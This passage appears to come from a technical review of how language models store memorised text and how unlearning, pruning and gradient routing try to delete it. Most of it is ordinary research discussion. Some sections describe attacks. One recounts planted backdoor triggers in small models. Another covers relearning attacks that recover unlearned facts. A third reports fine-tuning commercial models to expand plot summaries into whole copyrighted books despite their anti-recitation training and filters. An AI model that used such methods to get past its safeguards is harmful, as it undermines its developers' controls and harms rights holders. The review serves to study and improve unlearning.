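Basareh and colleagues also report that capacity grows exponentially with the width of the model. This is consistent with a fixed number of bits per parameter, because every person or place in their data has its own token, and so its own row in the embedding table. With 49,920 facts, the table held 99% of all parameters. Those facts contain about 700,000 bits, and the other 4,617 parameters could hold at most 148,000, even if every bit of a 32-bit number were usable. Most of the information must therefore be in the embeddings. A model can hardly store the digits of pi this way, because a token such as "159" has the same embedding in every text where it appears.

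### A hundred digits and three hundred neurons

Chang and colleagues ablate the top 0.1% of neurons in GPT2-XL, or about 300 neurons. Each has 1,600 output weights, for a total of 480,000. That is about 5,200 times the 92 parameters that 100 digits of pi would need at 3.6 bits per parameter. Counting the input weights as well doubles the ratio.

The ratio depends on the experimenters' choice to ablate 0.1%. Ablating 0.5% of the same model would have made the ratio five times larger, so we can't conclude from it that the model must hold the digits many times over.

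The calculation also assumes that the 300 neurons do nothing else. Suppose GPT2-XL were full of 332-bit passages, each stored only once. At 3.6 bits for each of its 1.56 billion parameters, it would hold about 17 million passages. If each passage used 300 of the model's 307,200 neurons, an average neuron would take part in about 16,000 passages. So a model with no spare capacity could still use 300 neurons for each passage, as long as the passages share them.

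By bit count, the 1,600 output weights of one neuron could store more than 1,700 digits of pi. But these weights form one fixed output vector, so the neuron can't write "358" at one position and "979" at the next. To produce dozens of different tokens in the right order, the model needs many neurons in different combinations. This uses the weights very inefficiently for a single passage, but the model gains efficiency by using the same neurons in other combinations for other passages.

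Training also does little to make a model store a passage compactly when it has spare capacity. The capacity figures come from models that researchers deliberately filled to the limit, so they show how little space a passage can take up when there is no spare capacity. A passage may take up much more space in practice.

The comparison is no more reliable in the other direction. Eichin and colleagues stopped Pythia-1B from reciting nearly all of 64 sequences by zeroing about 20,000 weights, or roughly 310 per sequence. A 32-token suffix contains at most about 500 bits, which would need 139 parameters at 3.6 bits each. We can't conclude from these similar numbers that the 310 weights hold the text. One wrong token ends a verbatim recitation, and some of the weights may only provide access to text stored elsewhere, so zeroing a small set of weights can make much more text unavailable than those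 weights could store.

### Writing the weights by hand

Bit counts don't show how the weights represent a sequence. To study this, interpretability researchers turned to a much smaller problem, which they published as an open challenge in 2026. A network with one layer of neurons receives two tokens and has to output a label. Each pair of tokens has a random label, so the network can only memorise the labels. The challenge is to write down weights that store as many labels as a trained network does, without gradient descent or any similar optimiser. Recalling a label resembles one step of a recitation, such as producing "358" after "159" and "265", though a real model can use more than two tokens of context.

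Their own solution assigns each label a group of neurons, and the groups overlap. For every token pair with a given label, the input weights keep all of that label's neurons inactive while activating as many others as possible. Each neuron has a negative output weight for every label whose group includes it. The correct label then scores exactly zero, and every other label should score below zero.

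For example, suppose label A has neurons 1 and 2, label B has neurons 1 and 3, and label C has neurons 2 and 3. For a pair with label A, neurons 1 and 2 are silent and neuron 3 has an activation of 0.8. With output weights of −1, A scores 0 and B and C score −0.8. No single neuron represents this pair. The network identifies A because both of its neurons, which it shares with other labels, are silent. Ablating neuron 3 makes all three labels score 0, so the network can no longer choose between them. In a larger network, a wrong label usually has several active neurons lowering its score, so the network can still recall the pair after losing one. As the network stores more pairs, more wrong labels are ruled out by only one active neuron.

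This construction can store a number of pairings that grows roughly in line with the number of parameters, as it does in trained networks. At 90% accuracy, it stores about 9.7 times fewer pairings than a trained network. If every answer has to be right, the gap widens as the network grows. A hybrid with hand-written input weights and trained output weights stores about 3.5 times fewer. Unlike this construction, trained networks seem to identify a label by which neurons are active, and their weights take a wide range of values, whereas the hand-written input weights are only 1, 0 or −1.

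One of the researchers has since said that AI agents working on the challenge found hand-written solutions that seem to match the capacity of trained networks. He was still checking them and had not published the details. A solution with the same capacity may store the pairings differently, so he had also asked the agents for weights that resemble the trained ones.

The same researchers found another construction that shows why matching the capacity isn't enough. It applies when the layer has one more neuron than there are input tokens. Each possible first token has its own neuron, and the second token sets that neuron's activation to the number of the correct label. The last neuron is always on. If the activation is $a$, giving label $y$ the score

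$$2ay - y^2$$

makes the right label win. For $a = 5$, label 5 scores 25, while labels 4 and 6 both score 24. The network can store every possible pair this way with only two neurons active at a time. By the researchers' estimate, this is probably close to the theoretical limit. There is no backup of any kind, since losing one neuron erases every pair that starts with a particular token. They doubt that training would ever produce such a network, but it shows that efficient storage can be highly local.

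Trained networks seem to spread what they memorise over many neurons. Boris the Brave's *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025) describes a small network that memorised a table of random bits, storing about 2 bits per parameter and spreading the solution fairly evenly over all its neurons. The best hand-built version stored 1.58 bits per parameter. Nobody can yet explain how the trained weights work even in networks this small, so researchers can't expect to recognise a second copy of a passage by inspecting a large model's weights and have to rely on ablation.

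### Looking up an athlete's sport

An earlier study of how a language model looks up facts also failed to explain the lookup in terms of single neurons. In 2023, interpretability researchers studied how Pythia-2.8B recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, using 1,500 athletes. They narrowed the lookup to a few layers. The first two attention layers combine the parts of the name, and feed-forward layers 2 to 6 turn the name into a vector from which a linear test can read the sport.

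They couldn't explain what the neurons in those five layers do. The linear test for an athlete's sport improved steadily from layer to layer, even on athletes it hadn't been fitted to. This rules out a strict version of the idea that the first few layers turn each name into an arbitrary code, which later neurons look up, because the vectors in the early layers would then give no hint of those athletes' sports. After six or seven months of full-time work, they largely gave up. They suspect there may be little structure to find, because knowing one athlete's sport is almost no help in working out another's.

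A choice among three sports carries at most 1.58 bits, so the whole set of athletes carries about 2,400 bits. The five layers have roughly 50,000 neurons. The researchers concede that this made the problem badly underdetermined, since many different explanations of the neurons could fit so few facts.

Their work does provide some evidence on duplicates. When the researchers interfered with the connections between the five layers, the sport lookup broke. The layers therefore appear to build on each other's results, so they are unlikely to be five parallel copies that each look up the sport and add their answers together. This finding is about facts rather than memorised text, and it leaves open whether two copies could exist within that chain of layers.

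### Many facts in the same weights

The theory of associative memory offers a more precise account of how weights can share their work. In the simplest version, each fact is a pair of vectors, a key $k_j$ (such as "France") and a value $v_j$ ("Paris"), and one matrix stores all of them as a sum:

$$W = \sum_j v_j k_j^\top, \qquad Wq = \sum_j v_j \,(k_j \cdot q) .$$

If the query $q$ equals one of the stored keys, that key's term is large. The other terms are small as long as the keys are nearly at right angles to each other, so the result is close to the correct value. Every fact contributes to every weight.

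Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, show that a feed-forward layer can work in the same way if it compares keys by the neuron activations they produce. They choose the input weights at random and calculate the output weights with a formula, without any training. For keys and values that point evenly in all directions, they prove that the right answer leads every rival by at least

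$$\gamma_{\min} \ge 1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{m d}} ,$$

where $F$ is the number of facts, $m$ the number of neurons, $d$ the length of the vectors and $C$ a constant. The 1 is the signal from the right fact, and the second term is the interference from all the others.

The bound also gives an idea of what ablation would do. Let $\rho = C^2 F\log F/(md)$ be the load on the layer, so that the guaranteed lead is $1-\sqrt{\rho}$. The formula sets each neuron's weights independently of the other neurons, so ablating a random fraction $a$ of them leaves the same kind of layer with fewer neurons, and the load rises to $\rho/(1-a)$. The guarantee holds as long as this stays below 1, which means

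$$a < 1 - \rho .$$

At a load of 0.4, the layer can lose more than half of its neurons and still recall every fact. Either half is enough on its own, since its load is 0.8. This meets the formal definition of duplicate storage, although nobody stored a second copy. At a load of 0.9, the layer can lose less than 10% of its neurons, and neither half is enough. In this kind of memory, recall that survives an ablation is a sign of unused capacity.

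Real models may differ, because the bound covers only the simplest version of the construction and trained layers are more efficient. According to the summary *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026), the constructed layers need up to 6 to 10 times as many parameters as trained ones, and the best version needs up to 3 times as many when it is part of a transformer. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues had already built such layers directly in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025). These constructions explain how recall can survive random damage without a backup, and they predict that this tolerance shrinks as the layer fills up. They don't show that a language model stores the digits of pi as a sum of this kind.

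A layer also needs some margin in ordinary use, because attention never delivers exactly the right key. A layer whose correct answers barely beat the alternatives would fail inside a transformer. Garcia and colleagues confirmed this by inserting trained feed-forward layers into a transformer block, which recalled facts reliably only once the layers' smallest lead was well above zero. Some tolerance to damage may therefore be a by-product of handling imprecise keys.

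The theory doesn't support searching only feed-forward neurons. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can recall every fact if the number of either attention weights or feed-forward weights grows in proportion to the number of facts, apart from logarithmic factors. In practice, Allen-Zhu and Li found that models without any feed-forward layers still stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures per fact. With 100 exposures, removing those layers reduced the rate by a factor of more than 1.5. In the hand-coding researchers' small transformers, adding a feed-forward layer let the network learn 60% to 373% more pairings, but it also gave the network more parameters. Attention can evidently store facts, though feed-forward layers seem to learn them faster.

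### Whether a full model has room for copies

Large models train on far more text than they can store. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth of that text. In their experiments on ordinary text, small models memorised individual passages until they were full. With more data, they memorised less of each passage and relied more on general patterns. A full model can't keep a second copy of everything it has stored without losing something else.

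A few extra copies of a sequence would take up very little of the model's capacity, though. The 5,540 sequences that Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro's unpruned GPT2-XL could recite contain at most 2.8 million bits, at 32 tokens each. That is about 0.05% of the model's estimated capacity. The model can certainly recite more text than this sample contains, but lack of space wouldn't prevent it from storing a second copy of any particular licence or poem.

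Training may not create a second copy of a passage the model already predicts well, because the copy would barely lower the loss. Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 0.98, a logit lead of 3.9 over a single rival. A second copy would double the lead, raise the probability to 0.9996 and lower the loss on that token by about 0.02. Using the same space to store a three-digit group that the model could previously only guess would lower the loss on that token by almost 6.9. A passage would therefore have to appear roughly 350 times as often as the new material for a second copy to reduce the total loss as much, as some licence texts probably do. But the model can also raise its confidence by enlarging the output weights it already uses, which takes no extra neurons.

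Weight decay penalises the square of each weight, so one weight of 2 adds 4 to the penalty, while two weights of 1 have the same combined effect and add only 2. Training with weight decay should therefore tend to spread a passage over more neurons. This would make storage distributed, but it would be duplicate storage only if the correct token's lead over the alternatives were large enough for each part to reproduce the passage without the others.

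The best evidence on what repetition does comes from Allen-Zhu and Li. In one of their datasets, every biography appeared in a single wording, and in another, a language model had rewritten each biography 40 times. Capacity was about 2 bits per parameter for both, although the rewritten set would have needed about 40 times the space if models kept a separate copy of the facts for each wording. So when space is short, a model doesn't store a fact again for every version it reads. The experiment can't detect extra copies in a model with room to spare, because it measures only whether the model knows the facts. It also tests memory for facts, which can be worded in many ways, rather than for verbatim passages, which have only one wording.

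To test whether models tolerate damage only because they have unused capacity, one could train identical models on random sequences at, say, 20%, 50% and 95% of their capacity, then ablate random neurons in each. If unused capacity is the whole explanation, the tolerance should nearly disappear in the fullest model. If it survives there, the cause must be something closer to dedicated backup storage. Random sequences, like the digits of pi, would also remove the problem of tokens that a model can guess without having memorised them.

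### Removing the smallest weights

For models trained on ordinary text, pruning is the nearest thing to such a test. In *Pruning as a Defense*, Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025) set the smallest weights of five Pythia models to zero and counted how many of 5,000 training sequences each model could still reproduce. In the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, they removed 35% or 45% of the weights. On average, the share of sequences it reproduced fell from 2.2% to 1.4%, and perplexity rose from 7.42 to 8.20. The model therefore still reproduced almost two-thirds as many sequences after losing about 40% of its weights. The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, lost only 10% or 15% of its weights, but its share fell from 0.65% to 0.12%.

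The larger model's tolerance fits the idea that it has more unused capacity, but the method makes it look more robust than it is. The smallest weights probably matter least, so removing the smallest 40% destroys much less than 40% of what the model has stored. The figures also seem unreliable, because the results for unpruned models should not depend on the pruning level, yet for the model with 410 million parameters they are about 1.5% at one level and 0.5% at the other.

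Pruning only the attention layers of the largest model reduced recitation further, to 0.8%, even though it removed fewer weights. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that attention layers store a considerable amount of information. But the model could equally have lost access to text it still stored. Perplexity also rose to 10.79, so the model had become worse at predicting text in general.

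By contrast, Eichin and colleagues stopped nearly all recitation in Pythia-1B by zeroing a targeted set of about 0.002% of its weights. A model can apparently lose a large share of its weights and still recite much of its memorised text, but it depends on a tiny share of them to recite. If Pythia-1B had had complete backups that didn't depend on those few weights, it would have gone on reciting.

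## Removing memorised text when storage is shared or duplicated

Deleting a text takes more than stopping the model from reciting it, because the model may still hold a duplicate or may only have lost access to the text. The deletion must also preserve other content that uses the same neurons.

### Learning which weights to remove

In *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2025) compared 17 ways of reducing memorisation, including the five scoring methods from Chang and colleagues' study. The best of their own methods, BalancedSubnet, selects individual weights instead of whole neurons. Each neuron has thousands of weights, so the method can remove part of what a neuron does and leave the rest, which should help when several texts share the neuron.

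BalancedSubnet starts by giving every weight a random score. At each training step it switches off a fixed number of the highest-scoring weights in each layer, runs a mixture of memorised and other sequences through the model, and computes

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-w)\,\ell_{\text{mem}} + w\,\ell_{\text{other}} .$$

Here $\ell_{\text{mem}}$ is the loss on the memorised sequences, $\ell_{\text{other}}$ is the loss on the rest, and $w$ sets the balance between them. Minimising $\mathcal{L}$ makes the memorised text unlikely while keeping other predictions good. Only the scores change during training. Switching a weight off is a discrete step that has no useful gradient, so the backward pass uses the straight-through estimator, which treats the step as a smooth function of the score. After training, the highest-scoring weights stay at zero.

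This objective handles duplicates better than Hard Concrete's does. A Hard Concrete mask can keep one copy of a text and leave out the other, whereas BalancedSubnet can raise the loss only by breaking every copy that its training prompts reach. A copy that only other prompts reach would remain intact. One weakness of the objective is that $\ell_{\text{mem}}$ has no upper limit. With $w = 0.7$, the objective favours a change that raises the ordinary loss by 3 if it also raises the memorised loss by more than 7, even if the model stopped reciting the text long before.

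The researchers developed the method on TinyMem, a set of small GPT-2-style models with 418,000 to 9.6 million parameters, some trained on number sequences and others on Wikipedia text. They planted two kinds of artefact in the training data. "Noise" changes random tokens in a sequence, and a model has memorised the noise if it continues the clean opening with the altered ending. A "backdoor" is a trigger after which the same token repeats to the end of the sequence.

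In a four-layer model of number sequences, BalancedSubnet cut memorised noise from 34.7% to 0.06% of the planted sequences, while accuracy on clean sequences fell from 97.0% to 96.1%. In a four-layer language model, it cut memorised noise from 13.1% to zero and barely changed perplexity.

The backdoor in the language model was much harder to remove. All five neuron methods left it fully intact. BalancedSubnet removed it completely but raised perplexity from 63.2 to 71.9. The researchers chose each method's best setting by adding the percentage changes in memorisation and perplexity, with a penalty of 100 for achieving nothing. Under that rule, a setting that removed the backdoor would have scored better than one that did nothing unless it at least tripled perplexity, so apparently no setting of the neuron methods removed the backdoor within that limit. Masking single weights instead of whole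 neurons wasn't enough by itself. Subnet, which also masks single weights but lacks BalancedSubnet's term for other text, left 97% of the backdoor in place and raised perplexity to 110.

For larger models, they used Chang and colleagues' 505 sequences for each of two Pythia models. The table gives the percentage of these sequences that each model still completed exactly, and its perplexity on other text.

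| Method | Pythia-2.8B, recited | Perplexity | Pythia-6.9B, recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 53.5 | 21.98 | 89.3 | 19.46 |
| BalancedSubnet | 9.1 | 23.02 | 6.5 | 22.73 |
| Subnet | 9.9 | 30.08 | 3.2 | 29.41 |
| Activations | 8.9 | 27.90 | 7.1 | 25.53 |
| Hard Concrete | 8.7 | 31.75 | 13.7 | 26.98 |
| Slimming | 31.9 | 23.22 | 58.0 | 20.14 |

BalancedSubnet has the best trade-off, and it took under four minutes on the larger model. Sakarvadia and colleagues describe its perplexities as close to the original values. That is fair for the smaller model, where perplexity rose 5%, but it understates the 17% rise for the larger one.

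Activations, the weakest method in Chang and colleagues' deletion test, outperforms Hard Concrete on both measures in Pythia-6.9B. Chang and colleagues removed one sequence at a time and counted damage to the others as a failure, whereas here the researchers removed the whole list at once, so neurons that help with recitation in general became good targets. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well any of these methods could delete one poem while preserving another.

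### Removing weight directions that few texts use

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) introduces an edit that, unlike BalancedSubnet, doesn't need a list of texts to remove. The edit relies on curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move in a given direction.

Earlier studies found high curvature around individual memorised examples, because a small change to the right weights is enough to break the recitation. Averaging over many texts reverses the pattern, so directions that matter only for a few memorised texts have lower curvature than directions that matter for most texts. Suppose moving the weights in direction A disturbs one text in 100,000, with a curvature of 1,000 for that text, while moving them in direction B disturbs every text, with a curvature of 1. The average curvature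 is then 0.01 for A and 1 for B.

Nobody can compute the full curvature of a model with billions of weights, so the researchers used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix $W$ they recorded the vectors $a$ that enter it and the gradients $g$ of the loss at its output, over about 20 million tokens. From these they formed two averages,

$$A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top] .$$

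The eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$ are typical directions in the input, and their eigenvalues $\mu_j$ show how strongly the input varies along them. The eigenvectors $u_i$ of $G$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, do the same for the gradients. Any weight matrix is a sum of components built from these pairs:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j .$$

The approximate curvature of a component is $\lambda_i \mu_j$. The edit keeps the highest-curvature components that together account for a chosen share of the total, and sets the remaining $C_{ij}$ to zero. In OLMo-2 7B, the researchers kept 60% of the curvature in two of the matrices in each of three late feed-forward layers.

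The separation between the two kinds of direction is modest. In one late layer, the flattest half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text, and the steepest tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text. The edit also still partly depends on a list of known memorised sequences, which the researchers used to decide which layers to edit and how heavily.

They compared it with BalancedSubnet on two sets of memorised text. One came from the model's training data, with 48-token suffixes. The other was a set of historical quotations that neither method had used, with 8-token suffixes. The last row shows a simpler edit that drops the smallest components of the matrix itself (its smallest singular values) without using curvature data.

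| Edit to OLMo-2 7B | Training text recited (%) | Quotations recited (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.59 |
| Curvature | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.84 |
| Smallest singular values | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.49 |

The curvature edit clearly does best on the quotations. In the 1-billion-parameter model it also left fewer quotations than BalancedSubnet (27.7% against 57.0%), though with slightly higher perplexity. Most of the gap between BalancedSubnet's own two scores could come from the difference in length, because a model that gets each token right with probability 0.938 completes 60% of 8-token endings but only about 5% of 48-token ones. In the larger model the simpler edit did about as well as the curvature edit, so the curvature edit's success is weak evidence that curvature in particular marks memorised text. Merullo and colleagues suggest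 that the smallest singular components may happen to line up with the flat directions.

The score on training text may be the most informative about storage. According to the paper's appendix, BalancedSubnet learned its mask on half of these sequences, and the researchers tested it on the other half. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary for general readers, instead describes the test sequences as ones that both methods had trained on. If the appendix is right, BalancedSubnet stopped about 94% of recitations of sequences it hadn't trained on. It could hardly have found the weights specific to those sequences, so it must have damaged something that recitations have in common. The edited model also produces mostly nonsense after the opening of a memorised text, which looks more like the effect of a blocked mechanism than the behaviour of a model never trained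 on the passage.

### Arithmetic and rare facts

The curvature edit largely preserved some abilities and damaged others. The edited model scored 95 to 106% as high as the original on logical reasoning, 93 to 99% on questions whose answer is in a supplied text, 74 to 86% on questions it had to answer from memory, and 66 to 74% on arithmetic. In one word problem about sheep, it wrote out the same steps as the original and correctly reached 20, 80 and 160, but added them up to 220 instead of 260.

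Accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original.

The edit may damage facts and arithmetic because they share weights with recited passages. But it also removes weights that few texts use, so it could erase a rare fact even if that fact's weights served nothing else. Merullo and colleagues add that low average curvature may indicate precise, specialised mechanisms as well as memory, and they don't claim to know whether arithmetic depends on those mechanisms or on memory. Whatever the cause, using the edit to remove copyrighted passages will also remove rare facts and some of the model's ability to add.

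Removing a whole class of directions could also remove duplicates, as long as the copies lie in directions as rarely used as the original's. The researchers did not test for copies, but they did repeat Huang and colleagues' stress test, in which prompts start at a different point in the text. With the best shifted prompt, the average recitation grew from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens after the curvature edit and from 4.6 to 9.8 after BalancedSubnet. They call this more robust than gradient ascent, where it grew from 19 to 35. The absolute increase is smaller, but the recitation roughly doubled in all three cases. They do not claim to have removed the memories fully, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

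### Retraining on some of the removed facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned that worry into a test. They begin with a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The information is gone if

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0 ,$$

which means that the weights after unlearning give no clue to the answer. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Had it dated from 1949, a model that had truly unlearned the year should end up with the same weights, apart from chance variation in training.

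Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so they estimate it with an attack. They take a set of facts that give no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply unlearning to all of them. Then they retrain the model on 628 of the facts and test it on 157 others. Retraining can't teach the model the second group, so any of those facts that return must have survived in the weights. The measure is

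$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}} .$$

The researchers tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. One raises the loss on the unwanted facts while protecting other text, one trains the model on wrong answers, and the third, RMU, disrupts the model's internal vectors when it processes the unwanted material. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three. The tests were multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing contributes to that figure. If the original model scored 75%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 66%, which preserves 82% of the original model's lead over guessing. Even when the researchers applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on other questions fell to 25%, the forgotten years could still be recovered.

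The results differed when the researchers planted facts themselves, by fine-tuning the model on invented people's birth years, and then removed them. Two of the three methods gave recovery rates below 35%, close to what guessing would produce, while RMU's stayed high. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to reverse, but they tried only one such dataset. If they are right, experiments that plant text in a finished model, including Chang and colleagues' injection test, may understate how hard it is to remove text memorised during pretraining.

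### What a return shows about copies

The ten-neuron example showed that the return of deleted information doesn't prove there was a second copy. Another of Deeb and Roger's experiments shows the same in a real model. They taught a model invented birth years while the upper half of its layers stayed frozen, until it got 98% right. Then they froze the lower half and applied unlearning to the upper half alone. Accuracy on the targeted birth years fell to 35%, while accuracy on other people's stayed at 82%. By the usual standards this deletion was successful and precise, but the layers that had learned the birth years were untouched. Retraining on some of the deleted birth years quickly brought accuracy on the others back to 83%. The unlearning had only blocked access to the birth years, so the model could recover them without a second copy.

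Memorised text may return when a model is retrained after neuron ablation. Holding the ablated neurons at zero during retraining helps narrow down why. If text unrelated to the retraining data still returns, it must come from other weights. Those weights could hold a second copy, or they could be the only place that ever held the text, if the search picked the wrong neurons.

When removed facts don't return, the result is just as hard to interpret. Deeb and Roger point out that each fact could remain hidden in a different part of the network, so that retraining on some would not restore the rest. This qualifies the good results reported for newer methods. With the method in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), retraining on two of five removed topics recovered only 9 of 60 answers on the other three, even after 1,000 steps. Those facts may be gone, or each may be hidden separately. *Robust LLM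 Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) ran Deeb and Roger's attack on models that had forgotten the same amount before retraining. Adding its technique, which targets minor components of the model's internal vectors, consistently reduced how much they recovered. Unlearning methods evidently differ in how much they leave behind, and measuring accuracy before retraining doesn't show this difference.

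The amount of retraining also affects what a recovery shows. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) cites a model whose accuracy on hazardous biology fell to 29.9% after unlearning with RMU. Training on five examples from outside the removed material raised it to 62.4%, close to its original 64.4%. Five such examples can't teach a model biology, so the knowledge must have survived unlearning. Longer retraining on related material could teach it again, so that test should include the control described in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026): a model trained from the start without the deleted data should not produce that data after the same retraining.

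These tests all concern facts. The most striking evidence for verbatim text comes from *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026). AI companies train their models not to recite copyrighted books and add filters to block it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text. The models then reproduced up to 85 to 90% of books that were not in the fine-tuning data, with single verbatim stretches of more than 460 words. The prompts described the content without using any of the books' wording.

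Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone made models reproduce text from books by more than 30 unrelated authors. Random pairs of authors and public-domain books worked about as well, while synthetic text had far less effect. Murakami's novels don't contain the other authors' sentences, so the models must have kept those from pretraining and only lost access to them, on the scale of whole books. This isn't evidence against BalancedSubnet or the curvature edit, because the companies had trained their models not to output the books and hadn't tried to delete them. One could test deletion with Deeb and Roger's design by removing a hundred unrelated passages, retraining on eighty and prompting for the other twenty.

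### Choosing the storage place in advance

All of these methods search for memorised text after ordinary training, which doesn't control where the text is stored. The alternative is to choose before training where a model will store certain material, then delete that part later. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by blocking gradients. Every token still passes through the whole network, but a mask determines which weights it can update.

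Their main procedure adds extra neurons to some layers, trains the model from scratch while steering what it learns from selected tokens towards those neurons, and then deletes them. A short round of ordinary training repairs some of the damage. They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model of children's stories, trying to remove stories that mention forests or trees. When they labelled only some of these stories, the procedure removed more than leaving the labelled stories out of the training data did. They attribute this to an effect they call absorption. Once the extra neurons handle forest stories, they also help predict the unlabelled ones, so the rest of the network has less to learn from them. Performance on other stories fell, and it fell further when the researchers steered more of the data towards the extra neurons.

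The same approach gave weaker results in a 0.7-billion-parameter model, where Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary text, so the deletion alone was not selective. After some repair on ordinary text and retraining on two virology examples, the increases were 0.18 and 0.03, which correspond to perplexity about 20% higher on virology text and 3% higher on ordinary text. These results, which Cloud and colleagues call striking, do show a difference between the two kinds of text, but most of what the model knew about virology evidently survived.

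### Memory neurons that switch on for particular texts

Gradient routing deals with topics, and *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) applies the idea to repeated passages. To find out why memorised text is hard to remove after training, they first trained models on 20,000 children's stories together with 100 that appeared 128 times. In a second version, the repeated stories had strings of random tokens attached. Removal using integrated gradients worked very well on the random strings and did little harm, but it worked poorly on the natural stories. For a simplified linear model, they also prove that gradient descent favours storing such text in the same features that support general prediction. The digits of pi resemble the random strings more than the stories, so they should be among the easier texts to remove.

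Strict separation didn't solve the problem. When repeated stories could update only the memory neurons and all other stories could update only the rest, the model learned more slowly and ended up clearly worse. The neurons that were to be kept couldn't learn anything general from the repeated stories. Deleting the memory neurons also did more harm the longer training went on, because they were active even on stories that couldn't update them, and the other neurons had come to rely on their output.

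Memorization sinks avoid both problems. In the main experiment, 70% of the feed-forward neurons are shared and learn from every text. The other 30% form a pool. Each text has an identifier that activates a fixed selection of about 30% of the pool, so the same pool neurons are active whenever that text is repeated. After training, the researchers remove the whole pool.

The method relies on the cycle of learning and forgetting, which Eichin and colleagues measured in Pythia, to put memorised details in the pool. Nothing forces the model to store them there. In the shared neurons, training on other texts keeps overwriting the details of a repeated story. A pool neuron is off for most other texts, so what it learns lasts longer, and the shared neurons have less to relearn at the next repetition. General patterns survive in the shared neurons because many texts reinforce them.

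Removing the pool raised the loss on the repeated stories from almost zero to about 66% of its value in a model that hadn't memorised them. The loss on new stories was about as low as after ordinary training. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained mostly on web text, removing the pool closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. Ghosal and colleagues measured loss, not recitation. Losses this high would probably end most long recitations, but the researchers left tests with strong extraction methods to future work.

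The method discards almost a third of the feed-forward neurons, and general performance suffers more in smaller models. It also requires someone to identify repeated texts before training. It still worked when 10% of the repetitions had the wrong identifier, but worked much less well at 50%. The method does not make single passages removable, because each pool neuron is active for about 30% of all texts. Deleting the pool neurons selected for one licence text would also remove part of what the model stored for many others.

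### Reserving units for a whole topic

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, adapted gradient routing to create selective gradient masking. This method reserves a few feed-forward neurons and attention heads in every layer for the material to be removed. The table shows how it treats each kind of training text.

| Training text | Reserved units while the model reads it | Weights that learn from it |
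|---|---|---|
| Labelled for removal | on | reserved units only |
| Labelled as safe | off | everything else |
| Unlabelled | on | all |

The method in the second row prevents the dependence that Ghosal and colleagues found. The rest of the network regularly trains without the reserved units, so it can work without them later. Memorization sinks provide the same benefit by switching off most of the pool for any given text.

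In the first experiment, the researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled to test how much Spanish the model would store outside the reserved parts. After they deleted those parts, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. Larger models leaked less, though the largest in this comparison was still tiny.

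The second experiment removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Reaching the same loss on general topics took 5 to 6% more computation than ordinary training. The researchers then retrained the model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it was as good at biology as a model that had never lost it, which took 350 steps. A model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also needed 350 steps, and a model that had unlearned biology through RMU needed 50. Needing as much retraining as a model that had read almost no biology is much stronger evidence of removal than a high loss straight after deletion.

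Shilov and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept, since they measured loss on small models and removed whole topics. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) later applied routing to larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters, but it targets unwanted behaviour rather than stored text.

### Whether storage has to be spread out

A transformer can apparently store much of what it memorises in a part of the network chosen beforehand and still predict other text well. Ordinary training is therefore at least partly why memories spread over neurons that also have general uses, and the architecture may not require it.

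It is less clear how far training can avoid shared storage. When Ghosal and colleagues dropped the pool of neurons meant to hold memorised text, about a third of the reduction in loss from memorisation remained, so the shared neurons still held something of the repeated stories. Maini and colleagues' earlier, related training scheme had isolated memorised labels in image classifiers. In Sakarvadia and colleagues' small models it prevented memorisation, but accuracy on number sequences fell from 97% to 42% and the language models failed to learn. Isolating memorised text seems to work only if the shared neurons can learn from the same text.

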